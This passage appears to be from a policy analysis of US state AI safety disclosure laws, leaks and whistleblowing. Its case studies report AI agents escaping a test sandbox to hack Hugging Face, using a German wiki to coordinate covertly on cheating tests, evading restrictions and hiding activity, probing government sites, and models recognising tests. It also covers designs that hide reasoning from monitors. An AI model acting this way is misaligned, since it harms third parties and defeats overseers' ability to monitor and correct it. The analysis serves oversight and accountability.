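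| **Summary of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models** | To the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | To the new office in the Department of Financial Services | To the state emergency management agency, normally every three months |
| **Critical safety incident** | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To the new office within 72 hours | To the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours |
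| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly set the start of the framework duty at 1 January 2028, though some summaries of the law give 2027. In both California and Illinois, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The ordinary deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that it hadn't discovered one until it finished investigating. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

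Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents too, but the civil penalties in the California and Illinois Acts apply only to large developers.

### What do the published documents tell the public?

A safety framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response and how it protects the model's weights. It must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

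A release report can be short. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators, but they do not have to publish the tests themselves.

These disclosure requirements don't set a minimum level of safety. According to the California Assembly analysis of SB 53, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Since large developers must follow their own frameworks, they have a reason to avoid precise promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, says that the company's risk assessment process "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". It would be hard to prove that OpenAI had failed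 to follow that statement. Flexible wording can also be legitimate, because a test that suits one model may be useless for the next.

Companies can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. In California, nobody outside the company routinely compares the redacted version with the original. The attorney general could demand the original during an investigation, but would first have to suspect that it contained something important.

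### What will the Illinois audits check?

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent organisation to audit it every year. The auditor will see the unredacted documents and check whether the developer is meeting its duties on frameworks, release reports and truthful statements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material failures and assess the developer's internal controls.

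The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state is also entitled only to the redacted copy, although the Act's exemption from public records law implies that officials will sometimes hold the full report.

The audit also does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in section 15 of the Act, because it is limited to section 10. An auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework's procedure for handling incidents, but the Act does not require a separate check on whether the company reported every incident to the state.

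### Which incidents stay out of sight?

Most types of critical safety incident involve actual harm, so the laws largely exclude near misses. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an agent escaped its test environment and did $10 million of damage, the damage alone would not make the incident reportable.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California and Illinois also exempt the summaries of internal-use risk, which concern the models outsiders know least about. In California, only officials with a specific need to know may read those summaries. The Act lets officials pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but has no such provision for the internal-use summaries.

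From 2027, California must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will combine and anonymise the information, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because the law covers so few companies. If only one developer reported an incident in a year, officials might have to describe it too vaguely for readers to learn much.

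### Can California check what it receives?

The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. SB 53 does not give the office power to inspect a company's systems, demand more documents or stop a release. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53.

The office also needs staff who can tell a serious incident from a routine software fault. It has begun to hire them, including Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, a source of money that SB 53 does not provide in California.

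In a Carnegie study, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and officials check their claims. A year after the law passed, the researchers found that several risks once considered hypothetical had become documented concerns, including models that broke into outside databases. They concluded that California still needed to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure officials received enough information about serious incidents. Basic questions also remained open, such as how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports officials should examine first.

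These criticisms have some credibility because the researchers support the law, which they call a critical first step. Some contributors have since joined companies with an interest in how the law develops. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, is at OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability and was running them in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, found a way out. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, looking for answers to the test. They accessed a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

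Hugging Face revealed the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI gave its own timeline in a technical report the following month. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face, the victim, on 20 July that its models were probably involved, and made the incident public the next day, after Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed the break-in quickly once it knew about it, but it noticed nothing until six days after the intrusion ended.

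OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a software service inside the research environment and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call said the test could continue. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, made fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

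According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not at first understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. The company accepted that, in hindsight, some early signs could have prompted a faster response. Its account is more credible for being detailed and often embarrassing to the company, but outsiders had limited ways to check it.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days at its offices. The review therefore did not cover the warnings in May and June. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future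 access and must consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it.

### The German website

DseWiki is a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. For about two months from May 2026, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on tests, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups.

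*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, made this public on 4 September, about four months after the activity began. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but had kept the incident quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in.

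The researchers' evidence was independent of those anonymous sources. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, and server records showed that much of the activity came from a cloud service the company sometimes uses. The records also showed that OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode, which suggested the company had found it before the researchers did.

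OpenAI initially said it could not respond properly to a report it had not been allowed to read. A spokesperson also argued that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that break-in. Four people told Reuters that some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false.

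After the article appeared, OpenAI confirmed the incident. It compared the agents' behaviour with cases it had already disclosed and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. Nolan notes that the company did not say when it learned of the incident.

The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI did not volunteer the information, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to answer a direct question. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, wrote to ask OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats sent letters to both companies in August, with 51 signatures in total. Anthropic's agents had reportedly broken into three companies during tests.

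The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the German website, but would not say when the report had arrived. Nolan writes that European rules require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. Those rules may not clearly cover the website. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a website full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

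### The government websites

On 9 September, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported more cases found by outside researchers. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. The agents had read only public information, and OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's passwords or altered its systems.

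*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce had already found details of some of this activity on the open web and shown them to OpenAI. The same day, Transluce revealed that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried a crude attack on the website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attack failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases.

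Transluce found other suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state government websites, including some in California, Illinois and New York, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. OpenAI said that its review was continuing and that most of the activity it had examined so far was routine research using public pages. Neither organisation's public statement shows how long OpenAI had known about each case, so the delay is harder to judge than in the two earlier incidents.

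### Did California require OpenAI to report any of this?

Only California's law was in force at the time. Nolan reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told her that the existing transparency laws would not cover them. They are probably right about the website cases, but the Hugging Face break-in comes closer to being covered.

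No one is known to have been hurt in the break-in, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion, so only the provision on deceptive models may apply. That provision excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents had defeated the controls on their test environment and attacked another company without human supervision, and an unsupervised cyberattack is one form a catastrophic risk can take. OpenAI could answer that breaking through a barrier is different from deceiving the people who built it, and that it had designed the test to elicit hacking. The state could reply that OpenAI wanted the models to hack the test's targets, not OpenAI itself.

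The agents on the German website were more obviously trying to avoid detection, and not all of them were taking part in hacking tests. But it would be harder to show that a message board about cheating materially increased the risk of more than 50 people being killed. Reading public government data falls well outside the definition.

If the Hugging Face break-in qualified, OpenAI had until early August to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and its public announcement would not have been enough. OpenAI may have filed a report, but nobody could find out through a public records request because the report would be exempt. The attorney general's lawsuit, filed in November over OpenAI's development and testing of its models, may make more of the facts public.

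New York and Illinois define an incident in essentially the same way as California. From January, a similar break-in would raise the same argument in all three states, but there would be only 72 hours to resolve it in New York and Illinois.

### Can voluntary disclosure fill the gap?

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally. The framework covers behaviour that has hurt nobody, so it can reveal near misses that the state laws leave out. But OpenAI chooses what to publish and can change the framework. It published the framework 12 days after Reuters exposed the German website.

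In late September several AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House. The accord is voluntary, so breaking a promise in it does not by itself violate state law. A company that falsely claimed to be keeping such a promise might still violate SB 53 if the claim was materially misleading and concerned catastrophic risk. If a large developer copied the promise into its safety framework, California law would require the company to keep it.

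Companies can also let outside evaluators examine things that no statute requires companies to disclose. But the company decides how much the evaluators may examine, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, and the evaluators need its permission to repeat the evaluation.

State law does not clearly require developers to reveal how much AI is speeding up their research. Faster AI research is not one of the listed forms of catastrophic risk, although it could bring such risks closer. A large developer that assesses catastrophic risk from its internal use of models must send California a summary, but the public cannot obtain it. Ziosi and colleagues identify AI that fully automates its own development as a problem California has yet to address.

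### The case for keeping reports confidential

An honest incident report can help attackers. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, software that other companies also use. Publishing the details before the supplier had fixed the flaws could have exposed those companies to the same attack. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for the public records exemption, finding that reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

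Early reports are also often incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI described the more capable model in the Hugging Face break-in as "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Publishing every report within 72 hours would spread many such errors, and companies might respond by having lawyers remove anything uncertain.

Aviation provides the best evidence that confidentiality can encourage candour. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Someone who expected a fine or a newspaper story might report nothing. AI developers could likewise be more willing to tell officials about a borderline incident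 if they knew the report would stay private.

However, NASA publishes many of these reports after removing the names, and American investigators publish their findings on major air accidents. Officials can disclose a problem while protecting the person who reported it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a review of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats reporters' anonymity, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices. A state could therefore collect near misses in confidence while publishing the most serious cases.

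The security argument is also a better reason to delay disclosure than to keep reports secret permanently. OpenAI told Artifactory's developer about one set of flaws on 6 July and published a detailed technical account of the break-in in August. California's exemption sets no date for incident reports to become public. The state could promptly announce which company had reported an incident and what kind of harm was involved, then release the technical details once the flaw had been fixed. Such a rule would still not have covered the German website incident, because OpenAI probably had no duty to report it.

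## What have leaks and employee disclosures brought to light?

Two outside researchers discovered what OpenAI's agents had done to the German website, and anonymous insiders revealed that company officials had known for weeks. The public did not learn either fact from a mandatory report. Such cases seem to support the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account.

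Leaked documents can reveal facts that outsiders did not know and can then ask the company to confirm. Public warnings mainly show what insiders believe. They can be good evidence of expert opinion, but they seldom give officials anything specific to investigate.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The internal document set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. The rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters story carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. One example accepted admiring comments about the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, although the rules forbade describing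 children under 13 as sexually desirable. Other passages allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and *Fast Company* had found that some of the company's sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. Anyone with an account could have tested for that behaviour, but only an internal document showed that Meta had approved it. According to the document, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules for chatbot behaviour. The document does not show how often chatbots behaved this way, and it says that acceptable answers are not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

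Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The company had removed the passages on romance with children that same month, after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which is hard to reconcile with the approvals. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently and said it had not revised other passages Reuters raised. Meta declined to release the updated rules, so outsiders could not check what it had changed.

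The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to announce an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chairs. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) asked for every version of the standards by 19 September. He also asked for records showing who had approved them, who had later changed them and what Meta had told regulators about children's safety. The leak made the request easier because Hawley could ask for the document by its title.

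Reuters did not name its source. If the source was an employee in California, the state's whistleblower laws would not have protected the disclosure to a journalist. Reporting to an official would have been safer, but section 1102.5 would still have required the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the rules broke a law. SB 53 was not yet in force, and it would not have helped because the harm was unrelated to the catastrophic risks it covers. New York's section 740 would have suited this case best, because it covers dangers that break no law and does not require employees to tell a supervisor first when a child's welfare is at stake.

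The software developer Willison (2025) found Meta's decision to keep the document confidential understandable but frustrating, because such documents are among the best guides to how these systems are likely to behave. The frontier AI laws would not fill that gap, because they require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which do not include how a chatbot talks to children.

### The design of OpenAI's Astra model

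Many AI models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. Companies read this "chain of thought", often using other software, to check whether an agent is doing something it should not. On 1 September 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, Astra, in a way that would reveal less of this reasoning.

In this technique, called recurrent depth, part of the model processes its own internal numbers repeatedly before producing any text. This saves computing power but leaves some of the reasoning in a form that people cannot read. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few "redlines". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless".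 He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused *The Information* of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited its use of the technique so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Some of the worried experts partly agreed. Their main fear was that competitors would copy the method and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Pachocki promised to publish more about the design later, but until then outsiders had no good way to judge how much of the reasoning OpenAI had hidden.

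OpenAI had been fairly open about Astra's other dangers. In early August it announced that it would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On the day of the leak it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which rated the model's hacking ability as "Critical", a rating it had never given a model before. OpenAI disclosed the model's capabilities itself, but the public learned from the press about a design choice that affects monitoring.

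European rules might have brought the same information to a regulator. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki helped write a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers report this information to the EU's AI Office. Such a filing informs officials but does not by itself inform the public.

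This leak is harder to defend as whistleblowing than the one from Meta. A model's design is a typical trade secret, and choosing an efficient design that makes monitoring harder breaks no law. An employee who reported the design to California's attorney general would have needed to link it to a violation, such as a broken promise in OpenAI's safety framework, or to a specific catastrophic danger. The source has not come forward, and the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October deny any involvement.

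### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico cited three anonymous sources with knowledge of the effort, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same scale of harm that SB 53 uses. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop the model, and that no other agency could suspend one. Outside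 evaluators would check the companies' models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation.

Anthropic said the draft represented proposals it had advocated publicly since June. That is fair, but a general proposal does not specify who can stop a dangerous model or what they would have to prove. Once critics had the text, they could compare it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's version was much weaker and might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that the draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, and predicted that they would compete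 to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

The criticism led Anthropic to tell lawmakers within four days, by 20 October, that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the text did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino had addressed details and missed the central objection. Anthropic had promised to change only the wording on state laws, which left the high threshold for blocking a model in place.

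This leak was useful because it let the public compare what Anthropic asked for in private with its reputation for wanting strict rules. It did not have to reveal lawbreaking or misconduct to be useful, since companies lobby legislators all the time and drafts change. The leaker may have had no connection with Anthropic. Congressional offices held copies, so the document could have come from a legislator's staff, whom the laws on retaliation by AI companies would not cover. An Anthropic employee who leaked it would have had no protection in California or New York.

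### A break-in that OpenAI kept quiet

A leak revealed an early 2023 security breach at OpenAI. A hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their technology, and took details about its design. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in 2024, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

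The intruder apparently did not reach training data, algorithms or customer information, so OpenAI had some reason to regard the breach as an internal matter. But the breach raised doubts about whether the company could keep its technology from foreign governments. The newspaper's information probably came from an insider, since OpenAI had told nobody outside the company.

### The letter from more than 1,100 employees

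On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). It warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

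The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories at publication, and Willison recorded 1,324 soon afterwards.

Unlike the Right to Warn letter, this one had the support of the employees' bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the earlier letter in 2024 withheld their names. Two years later, staff could sign the new letter by name without much fear because it did not accuse their employers of anything. It also did not ask any company to slow down, and Wildeford told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

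The statement disclosed no confidential facts, so its signatories had little need of a whistleblower law. It shows that concern about automated research reached the top of several rival companies, but it is weaker evidence of whether employees would speak against their own management. The personal comments some signatories added are more revealing. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

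Its influence is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in the same period that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links his change of tone to the break-in, which he said he had felt "viscerally".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the industry's own developers sincerely think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. The number of people who read it was probably smaller, though Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to 100 million people.

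Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. *Fortune* reported in its headline that he had spent three years at the lab, but that figure probably includes his time at OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, although he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic equity makes it more likely that he was sincere, but not that his forecast is accurate.

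He did not publish any documents or test results, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would do so later, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He came closest to disclosing something new when he described models recognising that someone was testing them, which he called a daily part of the work.

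Several people still at Anthropic supported Coxon. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". Their replies are better evidence than the original post that such fears are common inside the company. They also show that Coxon had not exposed a view Anthropic's leaders were trying to hide.

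Whistleblower law had little bearing on Coxon's case, because he addressed the public rather than an official and resigned before anyone could retaliate by dismissing him. He lost the equity because he left early, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo had faced a threat to equity that had already vested. Coxon's post contained opinions and no confidential details, so Anthropic would have struggled to claim that he had broken a promise of secrecy.

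### What did Congress and New York do about it?

Within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, lists some of the proposals:

- Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that a human could use to stop an AI system.
- Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
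- Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a special committee on AI with members from both parties.

The response was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI staff and included lawmakers who rarely debate AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). But Republican leaders in the House gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Coxon had offered a forecast without documents, so sceptical legislators had no evidence to check.

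His resignation may have added urgency to an AI safety bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, but it cannot have been the original reason for the bill, because Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". The sources cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) give the resignation too much credit when they say it largely motivated the bill.

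The warnings also drew a complaint from Senator Bernie Moreno. On 5 October he wrote to Amodei, citing Coxon and Hubinger, and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to buy its shares while telling them that its product might lead to their extinction. He called the company's statements "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*).

Julie Menin, Speaker of the New York City Council, invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October about a package of AI bills, and he confirmed that he would. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were also due to attend. Meta agreed early, and the other three accepted after Menin's office warned that they could be subpoenaed. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not answered its requests. One of the bills, sponsored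 by Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay as a result of their reports.

A witness at such a hearing has a better claim to legal protection than someone posting on X. New York's section 740 covers former employees and counts an elected local body as a public body. The testimony would still have to concern an employer's violation of law or a specific danger, and a general fear about where the industry is heading may not qualify as either. Coxon's employment might also fall under another state's law.

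### How do leaks compare with other channels?

Companies sometimes disclose incidents themselves, and outside investigators find others. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes an October report by the research lab Transluce that AI agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce said the methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempt to them.

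Unlike leakers, victims can sue for damages. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a California trial in which a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over social media addiction, in a case tied to more than 2,000 others. The case did not concern AI chatbots, but it shows how expensive such lawsuits can become for a company.

| Channel | What became public | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Leak** | Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Meta removed the passages on romance with children; a Senate subcommittee began an investigation |
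| **Leak** | OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | OpenAI gave up its threat to cancel vested equity |
| **Leak** | The 2023 break-in at OpenAI, reported in 2024 | Questions about the company's security |
| **Leak** | Astra's design, 2026 | OpenAI promised to publish more detail |
| **Leak, possibly from Congress** | Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws |
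| **Public warning** | Coxon's view of the danger, 2026 | Calls for new laws; an invitation to testify in New York |
| **Public warning** | The employees' joint letter, 2026 | Wide publicity; little clear effect on policy |
| **Victim** | The break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI admitted responsibility; California investigated |
| **Outside researchers, with details from insiders** | OpenAI agents' use of the German website, 2026 | OpenAI confirmed it and later published a disclosure framework |
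| **Outside researchers and the company** | OpenAI agents' activity on US government websites, 2026 | OpenAI continued its review |
| **Company** | Astra's "Critical" hacking ability, 2026 | OpenAI slowed the model's development |
| **Company** | The attack by Meta's model, 2026 | More concern about tests of AI agents |
| **Court record** | A former employee's claim that Altman lied about the exit terms | An accusation still in dispute |
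| **Required report** | The risks from government action in Anthropic's share prospectus, 2026 | Investors could consider them before buying |

Apart from the two public warnings, the table lists 12 disclosures. Five came from leaks, and insiders added an important detail to a sixth. This supports calling leaks a leading channel but does not show that they are the most important one. Employees may account for only four of the five leaks, because someone in Congress could have released Anthropic's draft.

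The channels also tend to reveal different things. Four of the five leaks exposed company decisions about a set of rules, a contract, a technical design and a lobbying position. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering these because decisions leave few traces outside the company. Most of the incidents involved computers outside the company, so a victim or an outside researcher could find the evidence without an insider's help. The 2023 break-in is the exception, since it affected only OpenAI's own systems.

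Leaks produced some of the quickest corrections. Meta removed passages before Reuters published its story, OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a week, and Anthropic promised changes in four days. Each company chose what to correct, mostly the things that had embarrassed it. The Hugging Face break-in led to slower but more forceful action, because a state attorney general can demand evidence and go to court.

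Any count like this favours cases that became news. It omits documents that journalists received but could not verify, and it is more likely to include a leak that forced a company to act than one that readers ignored. OpenAI accounts for more than half of the rows, perhaps partly because more reporters and researchers watch it closely.

The largest gap in the evidence is the reports that the law protects. If an engineer tells a manager about a dangerous fault and the company fixes it, the public will probably never hear of it. Warnings to the California attorney general are exempt from public records requests, as are companies' own incident reports. It is therefore unclear whether these channels have prevented more harm than all the leaks in the table or almost none. California's first annual report on covered employees' disclosures, due in 2027, should at least give some idea of how often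 safety staff warn the attorney general.

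## How well do employee disclosures work, and what harm can leaks do?

There is little public record of AI employees' private warnings, so the best evidence of their value comes from research on accounting fraud, fraud against the government and unsafe workplaces. In those fields, employees expose much wrongdoing that auditors and regulators miss, and often suffer some harm for doing so. The evidence is less useful for judging warnings about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

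### Who exposes corporate fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. The researchers started from shareholder lawsuits, filtered out the weak ones, and read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the alleged fraud to light. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24% and the other shares barely changed.

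These figures support treating both employees and journalists as important channels, but they do not show how many news stories began with a leak. The researchers credited the media only when an article did not attribute its information to a particular source, and they accepted that an employee might have secretly tipped off whoever seemed to disclose it first. Employees' real share may therefore be higher.

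The study's findings apply only loosely to AI. Every fraud in the sample had already become public, so the percentages don't cover frauds that nobody found. An accountant who discovers false invoices can also point to missing money, while a researcher who thinks a model could help someone make a weapon has a test result and a forecast, and an official may need to repeat the test to check either. One of the study's explanations probably does apply to AI, which is that employees come across evidence in their ordinary work that outsiders would have to search for. Outsiders can see even less of an unreleased AI model than of a listed company's accounts.

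### Do internal reports help?

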